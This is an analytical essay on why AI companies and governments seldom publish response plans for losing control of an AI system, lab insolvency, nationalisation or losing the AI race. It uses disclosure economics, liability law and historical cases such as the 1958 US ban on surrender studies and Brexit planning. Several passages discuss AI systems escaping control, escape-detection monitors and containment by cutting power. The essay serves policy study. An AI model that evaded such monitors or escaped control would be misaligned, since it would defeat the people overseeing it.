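# AI outcomes that developers and governments avoid analysing in public

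## Four outcomes and what it means to leave them unanalysed

Axios reported on 9 October 2026 that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other artificial intelligence (AI) companies were privately rehearsing for the public and political revolt that might follow an AI catastrophe (Curi, 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). OpenAI confirmed that it runs preparedness exercises, and Anthropic declined to comment.

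Companies that build advanced AI, and the governments that regulate, fund and buy it, publish a great deal about where the technology is heading. They publish much less about four outcomes that would count as their own failures: losing control of an AI system, the collapse of a leading AI company, the nationalisation of such a company, and defeat in the race to build the best AI. Public documents mention these outcomes as possibilities, but they rarely set out in detail what the institution would do immediately afterwards. It is often hard for outsiders to tell whether such an account doesn't exist or just hasn't been published.

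### The four outcomes

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its developer's or operator's control in a way they cannot promptly stop or reverse. Other definitions are broader or narrower. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, compared a range of them and found no consensus on several points, including whether people could ever regain control. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal covers systems that merely operate beyond the scope their designers intended. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, covers only cases with no clear way to regain control. Stix and colleagues sort loss of control into three degrees by severity and persistence. "Deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control is difficult to contain, and doing so may take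 great resources. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and could mean human extinction. An event that nobody can promptly stop is either bounded or strict.

For planning, the second degree matters most. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) uses the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible, and argues that only cases where control can be regained call for a response plan. When recovery is impossible, no means of responding remain, so the useful work is hardening power supplies, networks and similar infrastructure beforehand. Whoever built or ran the system, which may be a company or a government department, is responsible for the failure.

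Lab failure means that a leading AI company (a "lab") can no longer pay its debts or keep operating. A bankrupt company may still serve customers for months under court supervision or a new owner. This outcome is a failure by the company's managers and backers and, to a lesser extent, by any government that let its own services depend on the company.

Nationalisation means that a government takes ownership or effective control of an AI company or its models. The definition includes effective control because a government could decide who may use a model without taking any shares in the company. Nationalisation ends the company's independence, but for the government it may be a policy, even a popular one, so any official reluctance to discuss it needs a different explanation from the company's.

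Race defeat means that a rival company or country gains a lead in AI that the loser cannot close. Being a few months behind on a test does not count. A company leaves this outcome unanalysed when it says nothing in public about a competitor winning, and a government does so when it says nothing in public about another country winning.

One of these outcomes can lead to another. A serious loss of control might bankrupt the developer or cause the government to step in, and a plan for one outcome may not help with the next. According to Curi, the executives' planning concentrated on educating members of Congress, which would do little to help engineers stop a system that was still running.

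### A ladder of five states

An institution can leave an outcome unanalysed in several ways, and the differences matter. Suppose a developer called Larkfield rents its computing power on credit. The question is what it has done about the possibility that its lenders will stop lending.

1. Never analysed. Nobody at Larkfield has asked what would happen.
2. Analysed but not written down. The chief executive and the head of finance talk it through on a walk, work out that the money would last eleven weeks, and agree to keep it out of email.
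3. Written but secret. The finance team produces a forty-page memo with a week-by-week timetable, for the board and its lawyers only.
4. Published as a risk statement. Larkfield tells investors that it may be unable to raise money on acceptable terms and that this could harm its business.
5. Published as a response plan. Larkfield names the trustee who would take over its servers, the reserve that would pay for ninety days of electricity, and the order in which services would close.

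A risk statement is a public statement that an outcome could happen, without any account of how it would happen or what anyone would do. A response plan is a worked account of who does what after the outcome has happened. A risk statement can be accurate even if its writer has never thought about the steps a response plan would need. For loss of control, Gruetzemacher sets out a sequence of detecting the event, verifying it, containing the system, eliminating the threat and recovering. Containment alone means deciding which datacentres, networks or power supplies to cut off, and a plan has to specify who may give that order and on what evidence.

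Gruetzemacher finds that very little work addresses what to do once a system is operating outside human control. The response frameworks he lists come from research organisations such as RAND and Apollo Research, and none comes from an AI developer. But he lists research literature, which would not include a developer's internal procedures.

The rungs rank what outsiders can see, not how ready an institution is. Larkfield would be better prepared with a secret memo that its staff had rehearsed than with a polished public document that they had never opened. An institution can also be on two rungs at once, because a published risk statement may or may not have a detailed secret plan behind it. Rehearsals also blur the line between the second and third rungs, since an exercise may produce a revised procedure or leave only memories.

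### Self-censorship and its neighbours

Planning self-censorship means not making, not writing down or not publishing an analysis because of what its existence would signal or the harm its existence would cause. It differs from ordinary secrecy, which protects the contents. A company hides its pricing plans because rivals could use the contents, but it doesn't mind rivals knowing that it has such plans. Similarly, a developer may withhold the signs its monitors use to recognise a system trying to escape, because those details would help an attacker. The developer can still say that it has monitors, and usually who acts on their warnings, without helping the attacker much.

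An institution that censors itself would be embarrassed to publish even the table of contents of its analysis. Larkfield is censoring itself if it keeps quiet about a bankruptcy memo because the memo's existence would alarm its lenders, whatever it concluded. In practice, motives mix, and an institution can easily cite security to hide embarrassment, so it is worth asking how much it could have released safely but did not.

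Lying requires an assertion. A company lies if it announces a tested plan it does not have or denies having a memo it does have. A company that says nothing is not lying, though it may be content for people to draw the wrong conclusion.

Honest ignorance is harder to separate out. Perhaps nobody thought of the problem, or people tried and found no method. In *Beyond evidence versus truthiness*, Paul and Haddad (2019) contrast this "residual" ignorance with strategic ignorance, which somebody maintains because it is useful, and describe a case that fits neither category well. Regional authorities in Austria either did not collect individual vaccination records or did not share them, which made the national programme difficult to evaluate. Officials said that a central registry would cost too much. Paul and Haddad could find no intention to stay ignorant, but they noted that better data would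 also have created political difficulties by showing how far medical professionals were following the guidelines. They called the result "convenient uncertainty".

Much of the missing AI planning could consist of memos that nobody forbade or misses. This is self-censorship only if people didn't write them because they were awkward, which outsiders will seldom be able to show. Asking the people concerned can help. Kempner et al. (2011) asked working scientists which questions and methods they avoid, reasoning that scientists can reflect on a decision not to pursue something. Alvesson (2022), in *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations*, likewise looks at members of organisations who actively try not to learn about matters within their own jobs. Claims of ignorance after a disaster deserve less trust because they benefit the person making them. McGoey (2012) describes people in the financial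 crisis who excused their earlier actions by saying they hadn't known.

### Uncomfortable knowledge and fantasy documents

The anthropologist Steve Rayner gave the best-known account of how institutions come to leave out what they know. In *Uncomfortable knowledge* (2012) he argued that people and institutions can act only on a simplified, self-consistent version of the world, and that they make one by expelling whatever contradicts it, which he called uncomfortable knowledge. According to Breakthrough Journal's *Uncomfortable Knowledge*, the introduction to an issue in his memory, Rayner also spoke of "unknown knowns", things that people know but pretend not to, and thought some of this unavoidable. It becomes harmful when the institution needs the expelled knowledge for the problem it faces.

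Rayner named four strategies for keeping out such knowledge, which *How Planners Deal with Uncomfortable Knowledge* (Flyvbjerg, 2013) lists in rising order of sophistication. In denial, an organisation refuses to acknowledge the information. In dismissal, it admits that the information exists but rejects it as faulty or irrelevant. In diversion, it sets up another activity to draw attention away from the information. In displacement, it engages with the issue but manages a representation of the problem instead of the problem itself. An AI developer would be doing this if it tracked a score for dangerous capabilities and treated a low score as a substitute for knowing what to do if control failed.

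Flyvbjerg applied the scheme to the American Planning Association (APA), the professional body of US urban planners. In 2002 the association's journal published a study by him and two co-authors of 258 transport projects worth US$90 billion, which found the cost estimates so consistently misleading that lying explained them better than error. An APA press contact planned an ambitious publicity campaign for the study, but then wrote that the association did not want him to promote it because the press might portray planners as among the guilty. After Flyvbjerg and his co-authors took the story to newspapers themselves, the APA posted a comment that played the study down as "technical". Flyvbjerg reads the refusal to promote the study as denial and the comment as diversion. He was a party to the dispute, and the press contact later gave a milder account in which the article simply did not need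 the association's help. The case rests on the correspondence, because without it an outsider would have seen only that the APA issued no press release, which is ordinary for a professional body.

The sociologist Lee Clarke studied the plans that organisations do publish. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989, he went there to examine the contingency plans. He said they read like "fantasy documents", a phrase that became central to his 1999 book *Mission Improbable*. Clarke explains in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* that such plans promise more than officials and organisations can deliver and rely on wishful thinking instead of experience, so they cannot guide anyone in an emergency. According to his website, they serve to convince audiences that dangerous systems are safe and that experts are in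 charge.

Clarke's main example was the oil spill plan of Alyeska, the company through which seven oil firms ran the Alaska pipeline. State regulators approved the plan after insisting, over Alyeska's objections, that it include a spill of 200,000 barrels. Clarke's *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* lists the planners' assumptions: waves under two feet, a five-knot wind, flawless communications, and only about 5 per cent of the oil left in the environment at the end. The Exxon spill was 260,000 barrels. Reloading the barge that carried the floating barriers took ten hours. Responders had 4,000 gallons of chemical dispersant but needed nearly 500,000 for an effective response. By the third day the wind was blowing at 70 miles an hour.

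Guillén (2001), reviewing the book, thought its key contribution was to show how organisations turn uncertainty into a risk that looks acceptable by borrowing from disasters they understand. Electric utilities, for instance, modelled their plans for nuclear accidents on their plans for natural disasters. He also found Clarke undecided on whether fantasy documents have no effect or do harm by making people less vigilant, and suspected that they do harm. Clarke does not hold that planning is useless, and the book includes several disasters that realistic planning made less severe.

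Anyone reading a published response plan for an AI outcome can therefore ask whether the planners allowed for bad conditions and whether anyone checked that the equipment was there. Alyeska's plan fails on both questions. AI planners are in a worse position than the oil companies, which had earlier spills to study. In what Gruetzemacher calls a preliminary framework, the most serious class of response includes shutting down power and production infrastructure and accepting catastrophic collateral damage. Nobody has tried anything like this, and nobody can know how much of such a plan would work until someone tests at least parts of it.

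### What an outsider can infer from silence

Outsiders cannot see unpublished plans, so the absence of a plan from the public record does not prove that none exists. How strongly it suggests this depends on how often institutions that have such plans publish them.

Silence is good evidence that a company has no plan only where a company with one would have had to publish it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Larkfield has a plan for insolvency, and that 95 in 100 companies with such a plan would keep it private. Companies without a plan publish nothing. If the observer searches and finds nothing, the probability that Larkfield has no plan rises only to 1/(1 + 0.95), or about 51 per cent. Now suppose that a law gets 90 in 100 of the companies with plans to publish them. The same empty search would raise the probability to 1/(1 + 0.10), or about 91 per cent.

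Outsiders usually cannot justify saying that a company or a government has no plan. They can make a narrower claim, for example that a named company has published no account of who would run its servers in a bankruptcy. Any claim of silence should separate what an institution has published, what somebody has shown to exist in private, and what nobody has shown to exist but may still exist. In the Axios case, OpenAI has stated publicly that it holds exercises. The executives' rehearsals of a political revolt are private, and known through Curi's reporting. Curi does not report whether anyone wrote down the conclusions of those rehearsals, so written conclusions stay in the last group until somebody produces the document or a witness to it.

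## Why an institution may gain by not planning

Companies and governments stay silent about their own possible failures, although a well-known argument in economics implies that nobody should be able to stay silent about bad news for long. If a company could easily prove that it was ready for a failure but published nothing, its customers and investors would assume that it was not ready. Companies with middling preparations would then publish too, to avoid being mistaken for worse ones, and soon only the worst prepared would stay silent. Silence persists partly because outsiders often can't tell whether there is anything to disclose, and partly because a plan can harm whoever makes it, even when it would be good for everyone else.

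### Why silence should collapse

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a single seller of closed boxes that each hold between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number in each box, and buyers can count the apples after the sale. The seller may not lie but may leave a box unlabelled or say something vague and true, such as "at least six". A buyer who reads "at least six" concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have said "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, buyers assume that an unlabelled box is empty. Because the seller expects this suspicion, it labels every box with the true number even without competitors.

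This collapse of silence is called unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can withhold any of them but cannot falsify them. The buyer's best policy is to assume that anything withheld is very unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". The salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

The same reasoning applies to preparedness. Suppose four AI companies have each rehearsed a serious incident and scored 90, 60, 30 and 10 out of 100. If all four keep quiet, outsiders assume each scored the average, 47.5. The companies that scored 90 and 60 do better by publishing their scores. Outsiders then assume the two silent companies scored an average of 20, so the company that scored 30 publishes as well. Only the last company stays silent, and outsiders can infer roughly how badly it did.

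The argument holds only if publishing is free, outsiders can check what they read, and they know the company has a result to publish. If publishing has a cost, some companies stay silent. Smith works through models with a fixed disclosure cost in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes. If company values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and publishing costs 0.1, every company worth less than 0.2 stays silent. The silent companies are worth 0.1 on average, which is what a company worth 0.2 would have left after paying to publish.

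Readers' limited attention also helps the discloser. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the data, and the salesman reports the most favourable items. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which senders could reveal or withhold a piece of information. Senders withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were less suspicious of the silence than the theory requires unless they got repeated feedback. People who read AI companies' safety documents get little such feedback, since they rarely learn what a document left out. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) notes that AI companies can be selective about what they include in their benchmark results and "model cards", the documents that describe a model.

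### How silence survives

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that no competitor could use. One answer economists take from the paper is that outsiders cannot tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, because a manager with no news cannot prove it. A manager with bad news can therefore hide it by staying silent.

A simple case shows how much can stay hidden. Let a firm's value be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and let p be the probability that the firm knows its own value. An informed firm publishes if its value is above the price that outsiders put on silence. Call that cut-off x. The silent firms are then a mixture:

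- uninformed firms, a share 1 − p of all firms, worth 1/2 on average;
- informed firms with values below x, a share px of all firms, worth x/2 on average.

The average value of a silent firm is therefore [(1 − p)/2 + px²/2] / [(1 − p) + px]. A firm exactly at the cut-off gets the same price whether it publishes or not, so this average must equal x. Multiplying out gives

px²/2 + (1 − p)x − (1 − p)/2 = 0.

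| Chance that the firm is informed (p) | Informed firms stay silent below (x) | Share of silent firms that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

A firm worth 0.1 can pass for one worth 0.41 by staying silent if outsiders think there is an even chance that it has studied itself. If they are 90 per cent sure that it has, they value it at only 0.24. If they know for certain, the cut-off below which firms stay silent falls to zero and Grossman's result returns. A company known to have commissioned a report on its own insolvency is therefore under pressure to publish the findings, and it can avoid that pressure by keeping the report's existence quiet. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, found that firms also withhold less as investors become more likely to be informed.

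A rumour can also prompt a company to disclose what it knows. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, argue that when investors learn bad news for themselves, managers whose information is less bad than investors now fear will release it. This reveals that the managers had been withholding it.

These models better explain why an institution would hide a bad result than why it would choose not to find out. With p at 0.5, a firm that has never studied itself gets the silent price, 0.41. A firm that studies itself secretly can publish a good answer and keep quiet otherwise, and gets about 0.59 on average. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) applies this reasoning to firms that must pay to learn how dangerous their products are. Such firms learn more when they may stay silent about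 their findings than when the law makes them publish. If selling at a good price were all that mattered, the invented company Larkfield would have a secret insolvency memo. Explaining why it might have no memo at all requires looking at what could happen if somebody found one, or at what the people involved would lose by writing it.

Another weakness of the theory is that managers disclose bad news more often than it predicts, as Smith points out, possibly because they want a reputation for candour or fear being sued for delay.

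### Plans that cause the event

Some events happen because people expect them. Suppose a company called Larkfield owes money to ten lenders, who each decide every month whether to renew their loans. It can repay three of them from cash, but if four or more want their money back, it must close. A lender who leaves early recovers the whole loan, while one who stays earns 8 per cent if Larkfield survives and recovers 40 cents on the dollar if it closes. Staying is worthwhile only if the lender thinks the chance of closure is below about 12 per cent (0.08/0.68).

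Now suppose a newspaper publishes the finance team's memo on what to do if the lenders leave. The memo contains no bad news about Larkfield's sales or debts, but each lender knows that the other nine have read it and wonders how nervous they are. If the leak raises each lender's estimate of the chance of closure from 5 to 15 per cent, all ten ask for their money and Larkfield closes, even though its business has not changed. Staff can react in the same way. A leaked plan for coming second in the AI race could persuade engineers to accept offers elsewhere, which would make second place more likely.

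The best reason for secrecy about lab failure is that a leaked plan could help cause the failure, but this applies only where the outcome depends on what people believe about one another. Writing down what to do if an AI system escapes does not make it escape. A leaked plan for loss of control could still hurt the developer in other ways, by frightening customers or bringing in regulators.

Not every leaked plan starts a run. If Larkfield's memo showed a signed credit line large enough to repay all ten lenders, none of them would need to leave first, and publishing it would make the company safer. A leaked memo does damage when it contains no such solution. And since lenders react to what is new, they would learn little from the existence of a memo that every borrower has to write.

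### Promises not to rescue and not to surrender

A government may want AI companies to believe that it will let them fail. Companies that expect a rescue may take more risk because somebody else will bear part of the loss, a problem known as moral hazard. For example, a company might consider building a datacentre with a 60 per cent chance of earning $3 billion and a 40 per cent chance of losing $5 billion. The expected result is a loss of $200 million, so the owners would decline. If they were sure that the government would cover $2 billion of any loss, their expected result would become a gain of $600 million, and they would build. The project would be no better for the country, since taxpayers would have taken on an expected bill of $800 million.

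With these figures, the owners build if they think the chance of a rescue is above 25 per cent. If an official drafts a rescue plan and it leaks, raising their estimate from 10 to 40 per cent, the official has encouraged the gamble that may make the rescue necessary.

A government's promise not to rescue an AI company is worth protecting only if people believe it. Where government departments already depend on the company's models, its owners may expect a rescue whatever ministers say. Refusing to plan then does little to deter the owners from taking risks, and officials will have to improvise the rescue. A plan can make the promise more believable if it sets out how the company's services would keep running while its shareholders lost everything. Such a plan also gives the owners a reason to be careful. The argument against planning therefore applies mainly to plans that would protect owners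 and lenders.

The same reasoning applies to promises never to surrender. A company that tells its investors it will win the AI race, or a government that tells a rival it will never accept second place, weakens its position by preparing for defeat, because the rival learns that pressing harder might work. Staff and allies may also try less hard if they know there is a fallback. But a fallback can also make an institution harder to threaten, because it has less to lose.

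Not knowing something can protect a commitment better than keeping it secret. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a game in which an AI system learns whether a defender is strong or weak and can prove it to a potential attacker. When the defender is strong, the system benefits from proving it, because the attacker then stays away. An attacker who hears nothing can therefore conclude that the defender is weak. Averaged over both cases, the defender does worse than if the system had never learned the answer. A promise of silence made in advance would solve the problem, but nobody would believe it, because breaking it would be advantageous whenever the defender was strong. The idea that information can hurt the party who holds it goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling's work in 1960.

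If a government audits its own ability to win a race, it may be unable to keep quiet about a good result, so its silence would reveal a bad one. If it never does the audit, others can learn nothing from its silence. But this protects the government only if others believe it hasn't done the audit, and it doesn't make the government any stronger.

### Written plans in court

In a US lawsuit, each side can make the other hand over relevant documents through a process called discovery. A plan written before an accident shows that the company foresaw it, and a plaintiff can use that to argue that the company should have done more. The plaintiff may also ask for punitive damages, which are added to compensation as punishment.

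There is some experimental evidence that juries react badly to companies that have analysed a risk. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) gave accident cases to almost 500 people eligible for jury service, who awarded punitive damages more often when the company had systematically weighed the risk against the cost of reducing it. In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun considered this unsurprising after the public anger over Ford's cost-benefit analysis of a safety change to the Pinto.

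The finding does not apply directly to response plans. The companies in Viscusi's study had considered a safety improvement and decided that it was not worth the money. A response plan records an effort to limit harm, which a jury might well count in the company's favour. Viscusi's *Punitive Damages* also found that the way a company presented its analysis changed the size of mock jurors' awards. His *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* found that state judges made fewer errors about risk than the jurors did. Vidmar's *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* criticises the wider programme of mock-jury studies for error and overreaching. It is safer to say that lawyers have reason to worry about such documents than that juries reliably punish foresight.

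Companies have asked courts to recognise a "self-critical analysis" privilege, which would keep candid internal reviews out of lawsuits. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court let an injured plaintiff see the minutes of a ship's safety committee from before the accident. According to ALFA International's *Transportation Law* (2021), the court reasoned that organisations have many other incentives to hold such reviews. If that is right, the threat of discovery deters less planning than companies claim. In *Rigsbee v. City and County of Honolulu* (2019), a federal court in Hawaii admitted most of an official report on a line-of-duty death but kept the four pages of recommendations out of the trial. A rule of evidence restricts the use of later safety measures to prove fault, but the court held that an organisation's analysis of its own deficiencies is not such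 a measure.

A company can also have its lawyers do the planning. The National Law Review explains that attorney-client privilege covers an internal analysis only if it consists of communications made to obtain or give legal advice. A separate protection covers material prepared mainly because of expected litigation, but courts ask whether the document was a routine business practice, so a response plan, which ought to be routine, may not qualify. Engineers also need to read and rehearse the plan, and the more widely a company uses it this way, the weaker its claim that the plan is legal advice. Legal caution may therefore lead a company to keep the plan from its engineers.

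Legislators can change these incentives. In *Janell Brugaletta v. Calixto Garcia*, New Jersey's highest court held that a state patient-safety law shielded a hospital's internal analysis from discovery, though the defendants still had to provide other information. For AI, participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested "safe harbours" that protect those who disclose risks from liability. They thought developers may otherwise have strong reasons to suppress what they know. Some also favoured publishing general lessons while sharing detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies. These are the opinions of people who work on the subject, and nobody has measured how many AI plans go unwritten for legal reasons.

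Not planning also carries legal risk, because a court may find a company negligent for failing to prepare for something that any competent developer would have foreseen. As regulators, researchers and the company's own staff discuss loss of control more openly, the company has a harder time claiming that nobody could have foreseen it, and having no planning records becomes more damaging in court than having them.

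### Embarrassment

Asking for a plan often harms the person who asks before the plan helps the institution. A head of safety who writes a plan for losing control of a model admits that the safety team's controls may fail. A chief executive who has just told investors that the company will lead the industry cannot easily circulate a paper on what to do if it comes third. If the event never happens, the plan looks like wasted effort or disloyalty, and if it happens in ten years, the person who asked for the plan will probably have left the job.

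Colleagues may also take a request for an insolvency plan as a sign that the person asking doubts the company will survive. Suppose that one in ten managers at Larkfield has serious doubts. Half of these doubters ask for a plan, while only one in fifty of the other managers does. About 74 per cent of the managers who ask are then doubters. Anyone who wants a plan as an ordinary precaution will look like a pessimist, and may decide not to ask. As precautionary requests disappear, asking becomes an even stronger sign of doubt.

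This mechanism can operate without a leak or a lawsuit, even in an institution that would benefit from having a plan it never published. In its dispute with Flyvbjerg, the American Planning Association was reluctant to promote a finding that made its members look guilty. An executive has at least as much reason to avoid commissioning research that could produce one.

Embarrassment is also the easiest of these obstacles to remove. If Larkfield's board orders every department to write a failure plan each January, nobody can read anything into a manager's request. An outside team can write the awkward parts. Embarrassment is also weaker when the failure would be somebody else's fault. A finance ministry can plan for the collapse of an AI company without admitting a mistake, unless it has staked public money or its own reputation on that company. A minister who supports public ownership may even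 want to publicise a nationalisation plan that the company's managers would find painful to discuss.

### Private and social value

The institution that plans bears all of these costs, while much of the benefit goes to others. In an invented example, an AI company faces a 2 per cent chance of an event that would do $100 billion of harm, of which the company would bear $10 billion and other people the rest. A response plan would cost $5 million to make and would cut the harm by a tenth. The plan has a 10 per cent chance of leaking, and a leak would cost the company $1 billion in lost business.

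The plan has a 2 per cent chance of saving the company a tenth of $10 billion, so its expected value to the company is $20 million. It has the same chance of saving society as a whole a tenth of $100 billion, an expected value of $200 million. If the leak only moves customers to rivals that serve them equally well, society loses nothing, because the rivals gain what the company loses. Society does lose if the leak destroys something, for instance by breaking up a research team or closing a useful service.

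| Expected value, in $ million | The company | Society, if business moves to rivals | Society, if the leak's loss is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm avoided | +20 | +200 | +200 |
| Cost of making the plan | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Cost of a leak | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| Total | −85 | +195 | +95 |

Managers who act for their shareholders would not write the plan, although society would gain either way.

The risk of a leak accounts for most of this result. Without it, the company would gain $15 million by planning. With the other figures unchanged, the company gains from planning only if the chance of a leak is below 1.5 per cent, or if the damage from a leak is below $150 million. The $5 million spent on the plan hardly matters, so making leaks less likely or less damaging would encourage planning more than subsidising plans would. Requiring every AI company to have a plan might make leaks less damaging,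 because a leaked plan would then reveal nothing unusual about the company.

The other large assumption is that the company bears only a tenth of the harm. If the company bore all the harm, the plan would be worth $95 million to it, even after allowing for the leak. Planning would benefit the company financially only if its share exceeded about $52 billion. Courts could try to impose such a share, but a company cannot pay more than it has, and the largest harms are likely to exceed what any developer owns.

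The social gain is less certain than it looks in the table. The example assumes that planning does not change the chance of the event, but a plan could raise that chance by making the company careless, or by leaking and setting off the event it describes. An increase from 2 per cent to about 2.2 per cent would wipe out the $195 million gain, and an increase to about 2.1 per cent would wipe out the $95 million gain. Moral hazard and self-fulfilling plans can therefore be good reasons for society to want less planning, or at least less publicity, even when their effects are small. A manager's embarrassment is a poor reason, because it does society almost no harm. The example also assumes that the plan works, which is just as important. A fantasy document like Alyeska's oil spill plan might not reduce the harm at all, and the company would then have risked the plan leaking for no benefit to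 anyone.

A government that wants more planning also has to choose carefully what to make compulsory. Requiring companies to publish any plans they have would turn a 10 per cent chance of exposure into a certainty, which in the example would make planning even less attractive. Polinsky and Shavell reach a similar conclusion about product risks. If regulators could perfectly control how much firms find out, the best policy would be to require both the research and its publication, but regulators know too little to do that well. For example, US rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. A planning rule for AI companies would have the same problem, because Larkfield could comply in full by preparing only for the one scenario the regulator had named.

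## Earlier institutions that avoided planning for failure

Institutions avoided planning for their own failures long before AI companies existed, and in some cases hearings, investigations or officials have since revealed what happened in private. In 1958 the US Senate voted to ban spending on studies of surrender. In 2016 British ministers stopped most of the civil service from planning for a vote to leave the European Union. During the euro crisis, European officials left a government default out of their public stress tests of banks, and later prepared in secret for Greece to leave the currency. The Tokyo Electric Power Company did not add extra safety measures at its nuclear plants, partly because it worried about how they would look, until a tsunami wrecked Fukushima Daiichi in 2011.

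### The American ban on studying surrender

In August 1958 Thomas R. Phillips, a retired brigadier general who covered military affairs for the St. Louis Post-Dispatch, reported that three non-profit agencies working for the Defense Department were studying whether the United States could survive an all-out nuclear attack and keep fighting. He wrote that one of them was studying when surrender would be advisable. Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator who thought the country's defences inadequate, put the article into the Congressional Record. Newspapers soon reported that President Eisenhower was furious.

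People usually blame the episode on *Strategic Surrender*, then a new book by Paul Kecskemeti of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. Many took it for a government study of how America might give up, but Amrine (1958), reviewing it for Air Force magazine under the same title, found nothing of the kind. Kecskemeti spent 184 of his 258 pages on the surrenders of France, Italy, Germany and Japan in the Second World War. He argued that even a badly beaten country keeps some bargaining power, and that a winner who insists on unconditional surrender may be left with nobody who has the authority to surrender. Only thirteen pages dealt with the future. In one passage he supposed that a country might some day be able to destroy an enemy's forces in a single strike, so that the enemy would give in without fighting, but he did not mention America or Russia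 there. RAND stated publicly that neither the book nor the research behind it covered a hypothetical US surrender.

In *More About Strategic Surrender*, a letter to the same magazine, Phillips listed the three studies. One was a civil defence study by the Operations Research Office at Johns Hopkins University, which estimated that between 15 million and 90 million Americans could die. Another was Kecskemeti's book, which Phillips had not mainly meant and had called only "a straw in the wind". The third came from an agency that he had left unnamed because he had learned of the work in an interview about its general methods. The agency's director had told him that the studies cast doubt on the country's ability to fight on after an attack that killed 40 million people. Readers saw the word "surrender" in Kecskemeti's title and assumed that Phillips meant that study. When they found that it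 wasn't about an American surrender, many concluded that no such study existed.

Historians still disagree about whether the US government sponsored a study of surrender. American Diplomacy's *The Better Dead Than Red Amendment* accepts Republican leader William Knowland's assurance to the Senate that it had not. But a Defense Department official had already gone to the Senate to explain that part of a wider study of all-out war covered the conditions under which either the Soviet Union or the United States might be forced to surrender. Phillips identified that as the unnamed study, and the magazine's editors, who had earlier told readers that no such report existed, accepted the correction. His account fits the official's explanation better than Knowland's does. Even so, a study of when a country might be forced to surrender falls short of a plan for surrendering.

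An amendment to a spending bill by Senator Richard Russell of Georgia prohibited using money from that bill "or any other act" to pay anyone to study or plan when, how or in what circumstances the US government should surrender the country and its people to a foreign power. The amendment also cut off the salary of any official who proposed such a study or contracted for one.

Russell's reasoning resembled the commitment argument that preparing for defeat makes defeat more likely. He said he knew of no nation that had won a war after entering it with a plan to surrender. He also thought Americans needed to hear that their government would not consider surrender even as a theoretical exercise. He produced no evidence that anybody's research had encouraged the Soviet Union.

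Several senators disliked the amendment but could find no safe way to oppose it. According to American Diplomacy, two Republicans pointed out that voting against it would look like willingness to surrender, while voting for it would imply that somebody had been planning to surrender. John Sherman Cooper of Kentucky objected that the amendment cast doubt on the government's loyalty. Leverett Saltonstall of Massachusetts tried to return the debate to the book's contents. Lyndon Johnson, the majority leader, pleaded overnight with his friend Russell to give way. Frank Lausche of Ohio wished Russell had never offered the amendment, but thought withdrawing it would now do more harm than passing it. The Senate passed it 88 to 2, and it became law.

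The ban may not have changed any research. American Diplomacy states that the law had no consequences, and compares it with the Logan Act, an old and largely unused ban on private diplomacy. That judgement was made in passing, without a search of research contracts, and a ban that works by discouraging proposals would leave few traces anyway. The law's wording was also easy to get around. Russell had no objection to historical studies, so the law would not have stopped Kecskemeti's book. A researcher could probably have continued the unnamed study too, by asking when the country might be forced to surrender instead of when it should. Phillips did not report what happened to that study.

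No nuclear war followed, so nobody ever needed the missing plan, and the harm is close to nil as far as anyone has shown. The most visible cost was to the debate. Symington and Phillips had wanted the Senate to consider whether American forces could survive a surprise attack, and Phillips complained that Congress had legislated against studying surrender instead of facing up to that question. (He was wrong about the balance of forces, since the Soviet lead in missiles that worried him turned out not to exist.)

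### The British ban on planning for Brexit

In 1975, Britain held its first referendum on membership of the European Community. The government wanted voters to stay in, as it did again in 2016, but it still planned for a vote to leave. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Lessons learned from the EU Referendum* (2017) describes a "fairly intensive" programme, led by the Cabinet Office, which covered how long withdrawal would take, what it would cost, payments to farmers, tariffs and future trade. Officials also feared that a vote to leave would shake confidence in Britain's other alliances, so they drafted a statement to Parliament reaffirming membership of NATO, according to LSE's *Officials were ready for Brexit in the past* (2019). Patrick Nairne, a senior official in charge of the work, worried about whether they could give ministers a balanced account of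 the risks and opportunities, but they went ahead.

Before the 2016 referendum on EU membership, the British government's official position was that only the Treasury and the Bank of England would do contingency planning for a Leave vote, and only for the immediate shock to financial markets. Ministers were reluctant even to discuss a Leave vote. A month before the referendum, a member of a parliamentary committee asked Oliver Letwin, the Cabinet Office minister who oversaw the national security strategy, whether a Leave result might lead him to reopen it. He replied that he was carefully trying not to discuss that issue (Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, *National Security Strategy & Strategic Defence & Security Review*, transcript, 2016). After the referendum, he told other MPs that the strategy had not mentioned leaving because the government had firmly intended to stay.

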